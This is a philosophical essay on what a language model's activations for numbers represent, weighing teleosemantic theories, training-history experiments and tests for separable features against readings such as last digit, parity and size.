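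A description that is simple for us may also differ from the one that is simple for a network. To add mod n, a mathematician might split n into its factors. McCracken and colleagues found that small networks instead use a modest number of circles whose periods needn't divide n, and that whether n is prime makes little difference. The base-15 models trained by Fu and colleagues did develop residues mod 3 and 5, so the result may depend on the task. The fact that 10 splits neatly into 2 and 5 is not by itself evidence that a language model splits it that way.

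Geiger and colleagues give the best reason to treat simplicity as evidence, which is that neural networks tend to learn compressed solutions. If so, a network is more likely to have learned a simpler algorithm, provided we measure simplicity by what is easy for that network to learn.

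## Can the way a network was trained single out one variable?

Training affects what a network learns easily, but it may also affect more directly what its activations represent. Teleological theories hold that what a state represents depends on its function, which in turn depends on its history. If these theories apply to language models, two networks trained differently could have identical activations for 37 that represent different things.

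### What a state is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Most teleological theories define a trait's function as the effect that caused selection to favour traits of its kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, and the noise was a by-product. A heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, so we say it is malfunctioning. Teleological theories explain misrepresentation in a similar way, as a state failing to do what it is for.

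These theories differ on which part of the history fixes content. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads.

Karen Neander's theory bases the state's meaning on the system that produces it. The kimu's visual system responds to red and isn't sensitive to snorf, so selection can't have favoured a response to snorf, and the state means "red". Ruth Millikan's theory bases the meaning on what had to be true for the systems that use the state to succeed. Climbing helped only because the hill had fewer snorf, so the state means something like "fewer snorf this way". If someone plants a red flag among the snorf and a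 kimu runs towards it, the kimu has made a mistake on Millikan's theory but has seen the flag correctly on Neander's.

David Papineau also starts from success, but applies the idea to whole beliefs and desires. A desire's content is the result that led selection to favour that desire, and a belief's content is whatever must be true for the resulting action to satisfy the desire.

### Gradient descent as selection

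Language models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns one layer's activations into the next. The loss measures how bad the model's predictions are. In next-token prediction, it is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. Each step changes every weight according to a rule like this one:

new weight = old weight − step size × (rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases)

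In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) describe training as a form of artificial selection. On their view, the function of a configuration of weights depends on how it helps minimize the loss.

The comparison with evolution isn't exact, because gradient descent adjusts one network instead of choosing among many that reproduce. But some philosophers think selection doesn't require reproduction. Justin Garson, for example, has argued that a process only has to retain some things rather than others because of what they do. Training seems to meet this looser condition, since the weights have their final values largely because earlier changes toward those values lowered the loss.

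Training retains weights, whereas an activation lasts for only one run. On Millikan's account, a mechanism can give a function to what it produces. For example, an octopus has a mechanism whose function is to produce camouflage, and each pattern on its skin gets a function from that mechanism, even if no octopus has produced the pattern before. An activation could get its function from the weights in the same way, even when the model reads a sentence it never saw in training.

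Neander's and Millikan's theories could disagree about what a network's number activations represent, in which case training history would add a rival reading instead of removing one. Suppose that one component of an activation marks numbers that end in 0, and that later layers use it to predict text that suits a rough estimate, as in "about 50 people". On Neander's theory, the component represents the last digit, because that is what the earlier layers detect. On Millikan's, it may represent that the number is an estimate, because the predictions improve only when that is true.

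Neander's theory covers only sensory and perceptual states, so applying it to tokens extends it. Papineau's theory is even harder to apply, because a language model may have nothing that divides neatly into beliefs and desires. Papineau thinks that content is indeterminate in creatures without this division, and the content of the number helix could be indeterminate too.

It is also unclear whose purposes count. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) lists as candidates the designers' intentions, whatever corresponds to survival for an AI system, and the goals of the humans and the AI system taken together. Designers rarely have intentions about a period-10 component, so we could learn little about it from their intentions alone. The loss is a more promising source of functions for parts of a network because it affects the weights that produce and use those parts.

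### Properties that occur together

Fodor objected that selection can't distinguish properties that always occur together, because responding to one is as useful as responding to the other. Martínez's *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* shows that the problem arises even when the properties only usually coincide. In its example, an imaginary creature has a brain mechanism that switches on near orange, round things and makes the creature eat them. Most of these things are peaches. The mechanism could be a peach detector that sometimes gives false alarms, or a perfectly accurate detector of orange, round things.

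Suppose that in 100 encounters the mechanism switches on 40 times, 36 times for peaches and 4 times for other things. Each peach provides 5 units of benefit, and each of the 4 other things takes away 1 unit. Nothing else has any effect.

| Description | Correct detections | False alarms | Average benefit per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects peaches | 36, worth 5 each | 4, costing 1 each | (36 × 5 − 4) / 100 = 1.76 |
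| Detects orange, round things | 40, worth 4.4 on average | None | (40 × 4.4) / 100 = 1.76 |

Changing the description changes which events count as mistakes, but it can't change the mechanism's total contribution to survival. That contribution is therefore no reason to prefer either description.

The standard reply to Fodor is that selection depends on causes. The heart's pumping helped animals survive and its thumping didn't, although the two always occurred together. This reply rules out by-products, but it doesn't help with Democritus, because the peaches' colour and nutritional value both contributed. Without the colour, the mechanism would not have detected the peaches, and without the nutrients, eating them would not have helped.

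Martínez proposes combining the candidates instead of choosing among them. On this view, the content is peaches, the natural kind sustained by the reproductive process that keeps the colour, shape and nutrients together. Artiga objects that some things we represent, such as redness, may not be kinds held together by such a process. Artiga's alternative is that the content is whichever useful property best explains why the others occur together. For example, honeybees collect water to cool their nests. Being H₂O explains why the substance is liquid, evaporates and cools things, so the bees represent water.

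Both solutions are hard to apply to numbers. Arithmetic, rather than a natural process, connects "ends in 7" with "odd". If arithmetical explanations count, Artiga's rule might favour "is 37" as the content of the whole activation, since being 37 explains why a number is odd, ends in 7 and lies in the thirties. But this works only if all those properties helped the network succeed. For the period-10 component, "ends in 7" and "odd, with remainder 2 on division by 5" explain each other equally well. Artiga says that when two properties explain equally well, the content includes both.

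Fodor later concentrated on pairs like this one, whose members always go together. For example, a closed figure with straight sides has three angles whenever it has three sides, and vice versa. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a two-part reply. If two properties differ in what they can cause, selection can favour a response to one of them. If they don't, we can plausibly treat them as a single property, and any difference must lie in the representations. For example, one concept may have a part that stands for angles and the other a part that stands for sides.

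If the two descriptions pick out the same property, a more useful question about the last digit may be whether the network has a separate part for parity, and whether training kept that part because parity was useful on its own.

### The same weights without the history

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical duplicate of a person, called Swampman. Swampman would talk just like the original but would have no evolutionary history and would have learned nothing. Teleological theories therefore imply that Swampman's brain states represent nothing, which many people find hard to believe.

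The equivalent case for language models is a random number generator that happens to produce every weight in Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting network would answer 42 to "37 + 5 =", and every probe and intervention would give the same results as in the original. But if content requires training, the network's activations have no content. On that view, the activations of an ordinary downloaded copy of Llama would still have content, because its weights were copied from the trained network.

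Defenders of these theories reply that our intuitions about such cases are unreliable. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard assembling a copy of his car, except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Nothing ever gave the gauge a function it could fail to perform, even though we might call it broken. Millikan and Neander compare content with water. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but wasn't H₂O wouldn't be water, and a state could likewise resemble a representation without being one.

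Shea's response is less severe. As *The Concept of Representation in ML* explains, Shea accepts that a new Swampman would have no settled content but thinks it would acquire some by learning from feedback and developing stable patterns of success. The accidental copy of Llama would not learn this way if its weights stayed fixed. But its users might keep it because it gave good answers, and a generous version of the theory could count that as selection.

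Fu and colleagues found that networks can learn cleanly separated residues from either general text or long addition problems. Suppose both kinds of training produced the same arrangement of numbers. A teleological theory could still assign the two arrangements different contents, because one had helped to predict prose and the other had helped to add. On such a theory, we could not determine an arrangement's content by studying the finished network alone. We would also need evidence about what each part of the network did during training.

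### Removing patterns from the text

Fu and colleagues obtained some of this evidence by training transformers with about 300 million parameters on altered versions of the same web text. Each alteration removed some of the patterns that a model could learn from. The table gives the kappa scores of linear probes for the residue mod 10 (0 is chance):

| Training condition | What the model can still learn from | Kappa |
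|---|---|---|
| Original text | Everything | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers in each separate stretch of text | Surrounding words and some other numbers | 77.2 |
| 64 tokens visible at a time | Nearby words and numbers | 72.0 |
| 1 number in each separate stretch of text | Surrounding words, but no other numbers | 45.0 |
| 2 tokens visible at a time | One neighbouring token | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | Typical sequences of numbers, in unrelated text | 28.8 |
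| Every number replaced at random | How common each number is | About 0 |

The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 stayed almost the same in every condition, so something other than digits must explain why they persisted in the last one. In that condition, the researchers drew each replacement independently, with the same probabilities as in the original text. Seeing 37 instead of 38 therefore didn't help the model predict any other token. The model could still lower its loss by learning how often each number occurs, and these frequencies have peaks at the same periods.

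On a teleological theory, the peaks in this model don't represent last digits, because grouping numbers by last digit never helped the model. They are at most a code for how common each number is. This argument against the digit reading doesn't depend on the probe's failure, and it shows how training history can distinguish two variables that produce the same peaks.

The drop from 85.4 to 28.8 when the numbers no longer match their text suggests that the surrounding words are an important source of information about last digits. For example, we write 21st and 31st but 24th and 34th, so the last digit helps to predict the next token. The experiment doesn't identify which patterns matter or prove that training favoured last digits for their own sake. Numbers with the same last digit might have ended up together because they occur in similar texts for many reasons.

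The condition with one number in each stretch of text gives a hint that training can favour parity separately from the last digit. The kappa for the last digit was 45.0, so the probe got about half the digits right. If the probe could recover parity only by identifying the digit, and its wrong guesses were spread evenly over the other nine digits, it would get parity right about 72.5% of the time, which is also a kappa of 45. The actual kappa for parity was 85.9, or about 93% correct.

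Some of this gap may come from the probes, because learning ten classes from 1,000 numbers is harder than learning two. But a linear probe could not recover parity at all from a perfect circle of ten digits. The text around single numbers therefore seems enough for a model to develop a distinct parity component, whether or not its later layers use it.

Fu and colleagues also trained two of the finished models further on addition. The model that had learned from the original text improved much faster than the one that had learned from random numbers. The residues it had learned may have helped, but we can't attribute the advantage to them alone. Replacing the numbers at random had also removed information about size and almost everything else a model can learn about numbers from text.

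### Splitting a number into tokens

In another set of experiments, Fu and colleagues trained networks from scratch on addition, with no ordinary text. The numbers had up to nine digits and were split into three-digit tokens. Take 412,737 + 105,805 = 518,542. The last tokens add up to 737 + 805 = 1,542, so the last token of the answer is 542, and 1 is carried to the token before it. Each token in the answer is therefore a sum mod 1000.

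This requirement favours some periods over others. The sum 1,542 and the answer token 542 have the same residues mod 2, 5 and 10, because 1,000 is a multiple of all three, so a network that added using these residues would not have to correct them when a sum passed 999. It would have to correct residues mod 7, which are 2 for 1,542 and 3 for 542. Probes for the residues mod 2, 5 and 10 scored nearly perfectly on the number embeddings, whether the optimizer that adjusted the weights during training was AdamW or Muon.

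The shorter problems used single-token numbers with sums no greater than 999, so nothing wraps around. Fu and colleagues point out that the data are "identical whether read mod-1000 or mod-1111". As with plus and quus, the examples fit more than one rule. The probes for residues stayed near chance, and the peaks varied with the optimizer and the random seed, which sets the starting weights. With AdamW, the network trained from one seed could solve new sums, but the network trained from another couldn't.

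Long and short problems differ in more than how their numbers are split into tokens, so Fu and colleagues also compared two ways of splitting the numbers in six-digit addition. The network that received three-digit tokens developed clean residues mod 2, 5 and 10, but the one that received most numbers as single tokens didn't. Both were trained to add, so knowing that a network learned to add isn't enough to determine what a number's activation represents. We also have to know what the network had to compute from each token.

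The researchers' explanation for the particular periods is incomplete. They argue that adding mod 1000 favours strong waves that repeat every 1,000 steps, and therefore waves of every period that divides 1,000. But in a set of 1,000 numbers, every wave repeats after 1,000 steps, so all the strength could be in slow waves, with none at periods 2, 5 or 10. Wrapping at 1,000 rules out a residue mod 7 as a convenient code, but not residues mod 4, 8 or 25. The training history therefore narrows the choice of variable but doesn't explain why a network would encode the last digit in particular.

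### Changing the number base

Ordinary text uses base 10, so it can't show whether the familiar periods come from numbers themselves or from how we write them. The addition networks of Fu and colleagues show that the periods come partly from how numbers are written. These networks had clean residues mod 3, 5 and 15 in base 15 and none in base 16, even though parity and sums are the same in every base.

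This is good evidence about where the code came from, but it doesn't show that the code represents numerals instead of numbers. A notation can determine which properties of a number are easiest to compute. In base 10, for example, someone who sees that the numeral "35" ends in 5 can easily tell that the number is divisible by 5.

The base-16 result is awkward for the view that training produces a clear code for whatever is useful. The last digit of a sum in base 16 depends on the last digits of the numbers being added, as in base 10. If the base-16 networks learned to add, they must have used information equivalent to the residue mod 16. On Millikan's theory, some of their states could then represent that residue, even though the probes didn't detect it in the embeddings.

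A number's last digit in base 16 doesn't split into smaller independent residues the way its last digit in base 10 or 15 does, so it may be harder to learn, but it is no less useful.

### Descriptions with the same loss

The difference between what is useful and what is easy to learn limits how far training history can settle what the number helix encodes. That history can explain why a network distinguishes numbers by last digit at all, as the experiments with altered text do. But the loss depends only on the probabilities the network gives to tokens, so the loss, the gradient and every change to the weights are the same whether we say the network detected a last digit of 7 or an odd number with remainder 2 on division by 5.

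Two networks could store the digit differently and still have the same loss. Suppose one uses a single ten-valued variable, the other stores parity and the residue mod 5 separately, and both give the same probabilities on every input. Since they predict equally well, predictive success can't explain why only one of them stores the digit as two variables. The explanation would have to come from how gradient descent reached each set of weights.

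The optimizer is one such influence. On the same unaltered text, the transformer's kappa for last digits was 85.4 with Muon and 72.1 with AdamW. For Mamba-2, a different kind of network, AdamW scored higher, at 80.1 compared with 76.7 for Muon. The choice of optimizer is part of a network's history, but it isn't a fact about what the network's states were useful for. A teleological theory that used it to choose between equivalent descriptions would have to explain why a different optimizer should change what an activation is about.

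## Does the manifold encode one variable, several, or none in particular?

Experiments on trained networks and facts about their training have not narrowed the readings of the number helix to one. The helix may encode several variables at once, so that more than one reading is true, or there may be no fact about which reading is right. The case for several variables depends on whether the activations divide into parts that vary independently, and the case that there is no fact depends on what we should expect from a theory of content.

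### A test for one feature or several

Engels and colleagues define when a multidimensional feature, such as a circle, is really a combination of smaller ones. Take the feature's coordinates, rotate and shift them in any way, and divide them into two groups, a and b. The feature is reducible if some rotation and division satisfies at least one of these conditions:

- **Separable:** p(a, b) = p(a) × p(b)
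- **Mixture:** p(a, b) = w × p(a) × δ(b) + (1 − w) × p′(a, b)

Here p is the probability of each combination of values in the text the model reads. In a separable feature, a and b are independent, as with the latitude and longitude of places. In a mixture, a proportion w of the inputs have b = 0, written δ(b), and don't overlap with the rest, whose distribution is p′. The breed of a dog is a mixture if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time. A feature that satisfies neither condition is irreducible.

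Real activations rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so the researchers also use two graded measures. The first is the smallest amount of information, in bits, that the two parts share under any rotation. The second is the largest fraction of points that fit into a thin band, which is high for a mixture. Among 1,000 clusters of learned directions in GPT-2, the weekday circle, whose two coordinates shared 0.95 bits, ranked ninth on the two measures combined.

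The first measure is easy to work out for an ideal helix. Suppose that all ten last digits are equally common and that there is no noise:

| Parts compared | Shared information | Separable? |
|---|---|---|
| Period-2 component and period-5 circle | 0 bits | Yes |
| The two coordinates of the period-5 circle | At least 1.52 bits | No |
| The two coordinates of the period-10 circle | At least 1.52 bits | No |
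| Period-2 component and period-10 circle | 1 bit | No |
| Period-5 circle and period-10 circle | 2.32 bits | No |

Parity and the residue mod 5 are independent because each of their ten combinations has probability 1/10, which is 1/2 × 1/5. A code with only periods 2 and 5 would therefore count as two features.

Adding the period-10 circle makes it impossible to split the last digit into two independent parts. To split ten equally common points this way, one part would need two values and the other five. Each digit would then have a partner, and all five pairs would differ by the same step in activation space. But on a circle, a given step can connect at most two pairs of points. The period-10 circle is among the larger components in GPT-J, which favours treating the last digit there as a single feature with several dimensions.

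The mixture condition is less helpful for digits. Any finite set of points satisfies its literal wording, because some of the points always lie on a common line or plane. The condition is better suited to quantities that fill a continuous range.

The result also depends on which numbers people write. If 28% of the numbers in a text ended in 0 and 8% ended in each other digit, parity and the residue mod 5 would no longer be independent, even if the activations stayed the same. The graded measure is robust to this, since the two variables would share only about 0.06 bits.

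The test works less well for the tens digit. Over the numbers 0 to 99, the units and tens digits are independent, so a tens-digit circle that moves in steps would separate from the units components, while a smooth period-100 circle would not, because its exact position determines the units digit. But Engels and colleagues estimate shared information by sorting points into a grid with cells 0.15 wide, and neighbouring numbers on a circle at their scale would be only 0.09 apart. The test could therefore miss much of the difference between a stepped circle and a smooth one.

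The researchers acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and says nothing about what the network uses. In an appendix, they consider an alternative based on interventions. A part of activation space counts as a representation space for a task if replacing that part with its value from another input always changes the answer to the one for the other input. With P as the projection onto that part, x and x′ as the two activations, M as the rest of the network and h as the answer read from its output, the condition is:

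h(M((I − P)x + Px′)) = h(M(x′))

The aim is then to find the smallest such part. For the question "Is 37 even?", that part might be a single direction, while a question about the last digit would normally need more than one. The researchers set this definition aside because it requires a chosen set of prompts, but for numbers this is an advantage because it lets the same activation contain different variables for different tasks.

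### How separate are parity and size?

In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured the angles between directions for different properties of numbers. They put the numbers 1 to 9 into short sentences suited to particular tasks and recorded the activation at the number. In Qwen2.5-Math, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, they found a direction for size by regression and one for parity by taking the difference between the average activations for odd and even numbers. These two directions were 88.8° apart. The direction separating primes from composite numbers was 68.8° from the size direction.

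Hu and colleagues conclude that the model encodes parity independently of size. This would fit the view that the activation holds several variables, because later layers could use one without interference from the other. The result shows that parity and size don't share a direction, but it doesn't show that training separated them, because unrelated directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions are usually within about two degrees of a right angle anyway.

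The choice of numbers also affects the angles. From 1 to 9, the odd numbers and the even numbers both average 5, so any part of the activation that rises steadily with size cancels out of the parity direction. The primes (2, 3, 5 and 7) average 4.25, while the composites (4, 6, 8 and 9) average 6.75. The primality direction therefore includes a difference in size, which could produce the tilt by itself. Hu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, noting that composites become more common as numbers grow.

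The wording of the prompts is another problem. One of the parity sentences is "The set of odd numbers includes three", in which the model reads "odd" before it reaches the number. If the even numbers appeared in matching sentences with the word "even", the parity direction may partly reflect those words. The study also can't distinguish a number from its last digit, because every number in the sample has one digit.

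Hu and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in one task's activations lies along the main directions of another's. The overlap was mostly below 0.2, although it reached 0.36 to 0.42 for naming the next number and naming the previous one. Linear maps could still align most pairs of tasks, with typical correlations of 0.80 to 0.90. They infer that the model keeps the same arrangement of numbers but places it in a different part of activation space for each task.

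That account is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Each task had its own five sentences, so differences in wording add to the variance and may explain some of the separation. Nine numbers in five sentences also give only 45 activations per task in each notation, and a search for matching directions easily finds high correlations in such a small sample. If the account is right, 37 has no single activation to interpret, because where its activation lies depends on the task.

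### Must one content be right?

Realists about content hold that a correct theory would identify what each state represents, regardless of our interests. Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, reports one of Shea's reasons for a view like this. Many internal processes could turn the same inputs into the same behaviour, and a realist has to find out which the organism actually uses. Similarly, whether GPT-J has a separate part for parity doesn't depend on our interests.

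A realist can accept that the activation for 37 represents several things if each has its own vehicle, such as the period-2 component for parity and the line for size. The difficulty is finding a principle that assigns one content to each vehicle. Bergman (2024) points out in *Living with semantic indeterminacy* that, in the case of the frog, Neander's view favours the small dark speck and Millikan's favours the insect, and neither answer is obviously better. Philosophers have proposed several further conditions for choosing between such candidates, but none has won broad agreement. A realist has even fewer grounds for choosing between "ends in 7" and "odd, with remainder 2 on division by 5", because the only differences lie in how the vehicle is built.

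### One state with many contents

Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, argue that neuroscientists routinely assign several contents to one state, which they call content multiplicity. Their simplest example has two neurons whose activity depends on two quantities, X and Y:

n₁ = X/2 + Y/2

n₂ = X/2 − Y/2

If X is 6 and Y is 2, then n₁ is 4 and n₂ is 2. But n₁ would also be 4 if X were 5 and Y were 3, so you can't determine either quantity from the first neuron alone, and the same is true of the second. You can determine both from the two neurons together, because n₁ + n₂ = X and n₁ − n₂ = Y.

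Their main case is an experiment by Mante and colleagues (2013), in which monkeys watched moving red and green dots. A cue told them to report either the main direction of movement or the main colour. Most of the recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded to a mixture of movement, colour and other factors. Across the population, however, one direction in the space of neural activity tracked movement, and another, roughly at right angles to it, tracked colour in the same trials. Researchers describe number activations similarly when they find size along one direction and parity along another.

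Hacohen and Vishne see a puzzle here because they think a state that represents X represents only X. They compare this exclusivity to legal marriage, where one person can have two spouses only if each marriage holds in a different country. Similarly, a state can represent both movement and colour only if each content is relative to something different, such as a biological function or a later process. But a brain has all its functions and later processes at once, and only researchers single one out, when they choose what to explain. Hacohen and Vishne conclude that the content of a neural representation depends partly on researchers' interests.

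This view fits how people explain what models do. Someone who wants to know why a model answers 47 instead of 42 has reason to describe its activations in terms of parity, and someone who wants to know why it treats 37 as larger than 29 has reason to describe them in terms of size. The explainer's interests play only a modest role, because they select among relations that exist anyway. The drawback is that two researchers could assign different contents to the same activation, and so disagree about whether it was in error, without either being wrong about the network.

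The weakest part of the argument is its requirement that someone single out one relation. A couple can be legally married in one country even when nobody is thinking about that country. Likewise, it could be a fact that an activation represents parity relative to one group of neurons and size relative to another. Hacohen and Vishne reply that this only moves the problem, since there are still two groups and nothing in nature singles out one of them. But the two facts are compatible, so it isn't clear why one would need to be singled out.

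Their claim that representation is exclusive also applies only to properties that are not coextensive. Even if the argument succeeds for parity and size, it does not settle how to treat two descriptions of the same last digit.

### Is content only a gloss?

The philosopher Frances Egan gives researchers' interests a larger role. Heemskerk (2025) reconstructs her argument in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* to reply to it. According to Egan, a complete explanation of a cognitive ability specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the algorithms and structures that compute it, and the things in the environment that its states reliably vary with. On her view, content is a gloss, a convenient description that relates this explanation to what we wanted to understand. A scientist could say that a brain state represents a face, a "face-like shape" or "two dots above a curved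 line", since the state correlates with all three, but chooses "face" because it communicates best.

Egan's view helps separate factual disputes about the helix from verbal ones. Whether a network adds mod 10 or adds mod 2 and mod 5 separately is a factual question about its algorithm, so the answer is part of the explanation itself. Once we know the algorithm and what its states vary with, whether we call a state "ends in 7" or "odd, with remainder 2 on division by 5" is only a choice of wording.

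But the mathematical function may be no easier to determine than the content. Heemskerk notes that several functions can describe the same neural state, and different algorithms can pass the same intervention tests on a network. The division between explanation and gloss is also less clear for arithmetic than for vision. The contents Egan discusses are usually things in the environment, such as faces, whereas the candidate contents of the helix already appear in the mathematical description.

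Heemskerk accepts Egan's two standards for when content is part of an explanation. Scientists must use the content to tell states apart, and an objective relation must determine what the content is. Heemskerk argues in reply that Chang and Tsao's (2017) study of macaque monkeys meets both. Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for shape, such as the positions of the hairline and eyes, and 25 for appearance, such as skin texture. Some cells responded mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance, but both kinds did the same calculation, multiplying the 50 numbers by a set of weights and adding the results. Heemskerk argues that because the calculation is the same, the scientists could distinguish the cells only by what they encode.

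Egan could answer that different weights define different functions. Heemskerk responds that no mathematical principle determines the weights, which depend on the aspects of a face that each cell responds to. This is true, but Egan's explanation already includes facts about what a state reliably varies with, so the example doesn't clearly require anything beyond those facts.

The reply is stronger on which of these correlations matter. Faces usually occur with hands, but hands play no part in recognizing faces. Heemskerk proposes that content is limited to what earlier parts of a system can detect and later parts can decode. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the neurons that receive its signals treat any rate above 50 as 50. A scientist could use the neuron's activity to tell the colours apart, but the rest of the brain could not.

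Researchers can test more directly what later parts of a language model decode than what later areas of a brain decode. How those brain areas decode face shape is still a hypothesis. The limit does not rule out equivalent descriptions, but Heemskerk regards indeterminacy as benign when both descriptions isolate the same phenomenon. The realist and Egan would therefore probably agree that the choice of words for the last digit explains nothing.

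### Accepting several answers

Bergman proposes treating some indeterminacy as a real feature of representations instead of a failure of our theories. On this view, a state that meets a theory's conditions for several contents has all those contents, which together form its "indeterminacy profile". A theory can still exclude other contents. For example, a teleological theory could include both the speck and the insect in the profile of the frog's state but exclude everything that played no part in the success of the frog's ancestors.

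An obvious objection is that such a state could never be wrong. Bergman replies that each content has its own standard of correctness, so a state can be right in some respects and wrong in others. For example, if the profile includes size, parity and the last digit, turning only the period-10 circle in the activation for 37 to the position for 2 leaves size and parity correct but makes the last digit wrong.

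A profile can also explain more than any single content in it. As with the frog's speck and insect, the content that a state indicates most reliably may not be the one that best explains the behaviour. The activation for 37 may indicate the numeral "37" most reliably, while the number itself better explains the model's answer to 37 + 5. Bergman suggests scoring each content on both reliability and explanatory value. Drawing on Egan, Bergman argues that scientists usually name only one content as shorthand for the whole profile, and choose it according to what they are trying to explain.

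The proposal weakens the usual link between correctness and truth. Most philosophers think a representation is either true or false, but a state with a profile can be partly correct. The profile may also contain contents that almost nobody would accept, such as the image on the frog's retina, and Bergman leaves open whether to accept these or adopt a stricter theory. Bergman now thinks the vagueness of words like "tall" is probably a different phenomenon, because a profile is a definite list and a vague word has no such list of acceptable cut-off points. Vagueness once seemed to provide independent support for the proposal, since the meaning of vague words appears unsettled in a similar way.

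Accepting indeterminate content is easiest to justify for the two descriptions of the last digit, since no number could make one correct and the other incorrect. It is riskier for size and the residue mod 100. If the activation for 37 also occurred for 137, it would match 137's residue but not its size, and whether the model treats this as an error could affect its answers. Declaring the content indeterminate before running such tests would be premature.

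### Content relative to a reader

On another view, an activation represents something only to a particular reader. The activation for 37 could represent parity to neurons that depend on the period-2 component and size to neurons that depend on the line. We would no longer have to ask what the helix represents overall. This view keeps content independent of researchers' interests and fits the evidence that some neurons handle particular decimal digits. It also makes many disputes testable, because researchers can intervene on the activation and see which changes affect a given reader.

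The main problem with letting content depend on the reader is that one activation could have too many contents. If every neuron that GPT-J uses for addition is a reader with its own weights, the same activation might have thousands of slightly different contents, most of which have no ordinary name. We could group the neurons into larger readers, but we would need a principled way to decide where to draw the boundaries.

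A reader's response alone doesn't determine the content either, because the disjunction problem arises again. If a neuron responds to every odd number and also to 40, we need a further standard to call the response to 40 a mistake rather than part of what the neuron represents. That standard could be success at the task or the neuron's role during training.

### Which state does the representing?

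Each of these positions assumes we can say which state has the content. Burnston questions this assumption for the experiment with moving dots. Shea describes the monkeys' prefrontal cortex as having one vehicle for both the movement and colour of the dots, and another for the cue. Burnston asks why it shouldn't have two vehicles for the dots, or one for everything. The same neurons contribute to all of these vehicles, so the neurons' locations can't show which description is right.

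Burnston proposes counting vehicles by their effects. Two contents have distinct vehicles if changes in each affect the system's activity differently and those effects help it perform its task. Mante and colleagues built an artificial network that illustrates this. When movement was relevant, a brief pulse of information about movement shifted the network towards a choice, while a pulse about colour had no lasting effect on the choice. When colour was relevant, the pattern reversed.

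This condition reasonably separates movement from colour, but digits satisfy it too easily. On a plain circle of ten digits, changing only the parity of 2 gives 7, a turn of 180°. Keeping the parity and increasing the residue mod 5 by one gives 8, a turn of 216°. The two changes have different effects and both matter for addition, so by this standard the circle would contain two vehicles, although it has no separate part for either variable. A stricter condition would also require that we can change one part of the activation without changing the other.

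Mace's *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* raises a more general difficulty. Some philosophers, including Egan, doubt that content is objective but hold that its vehicles, the neural patterns that carry it, are real. A common reason to believe that such a pattern is real is that scientists can find it again, perhaps in another brain or with another instrument. But they need a standard of similarity to decide that it is the same pattern. In a single neuron, the vehicle could be each electrical spike, a sequence of spikes or the average firing rate, and two recordings can match on one of these and differ on another.

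Neuroscientists deal with the differences by coarse-graining, averaging or smoothing some of them away. Mace considers this good scientific practice, but it doesn't guarantee that the brain uses the resulting pattern. Averaging can merge several vehicles into one or remove a detail that matters. Manipulating the brain doesn't fully solve the problem either, because current methods are too imprecise to show which property produced the effect.

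The number helix is also coarse-grained, since its formula keeps only nine terms. Someone who takes the period-2 component as the vehicle will naturally say it represents parity. If the vehicle is the group of components with periods 2, 5 and 10, its content looks like the last digit, and if it is the whole activation, the best candidate may be the number 37. Some apparent disagreements about content could therefore be disagreements about which part of the activation to consider.

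Researchers can record every entry of a language model's activation exactly and replace any part of it, which removes one source of Mace's problem. They still have to decide which parts belong together. One could object that Mace's argument would undermine far more than neural representations, since every scientific object depends on some standard of similarity. Mace allows that a theory could supply the standard if it explained why the chosen properties matter to what the system does. For the helix, the theory would have to explain why the fitted directions form a unit even though they don't reproduce the complete activation's effect on addition.
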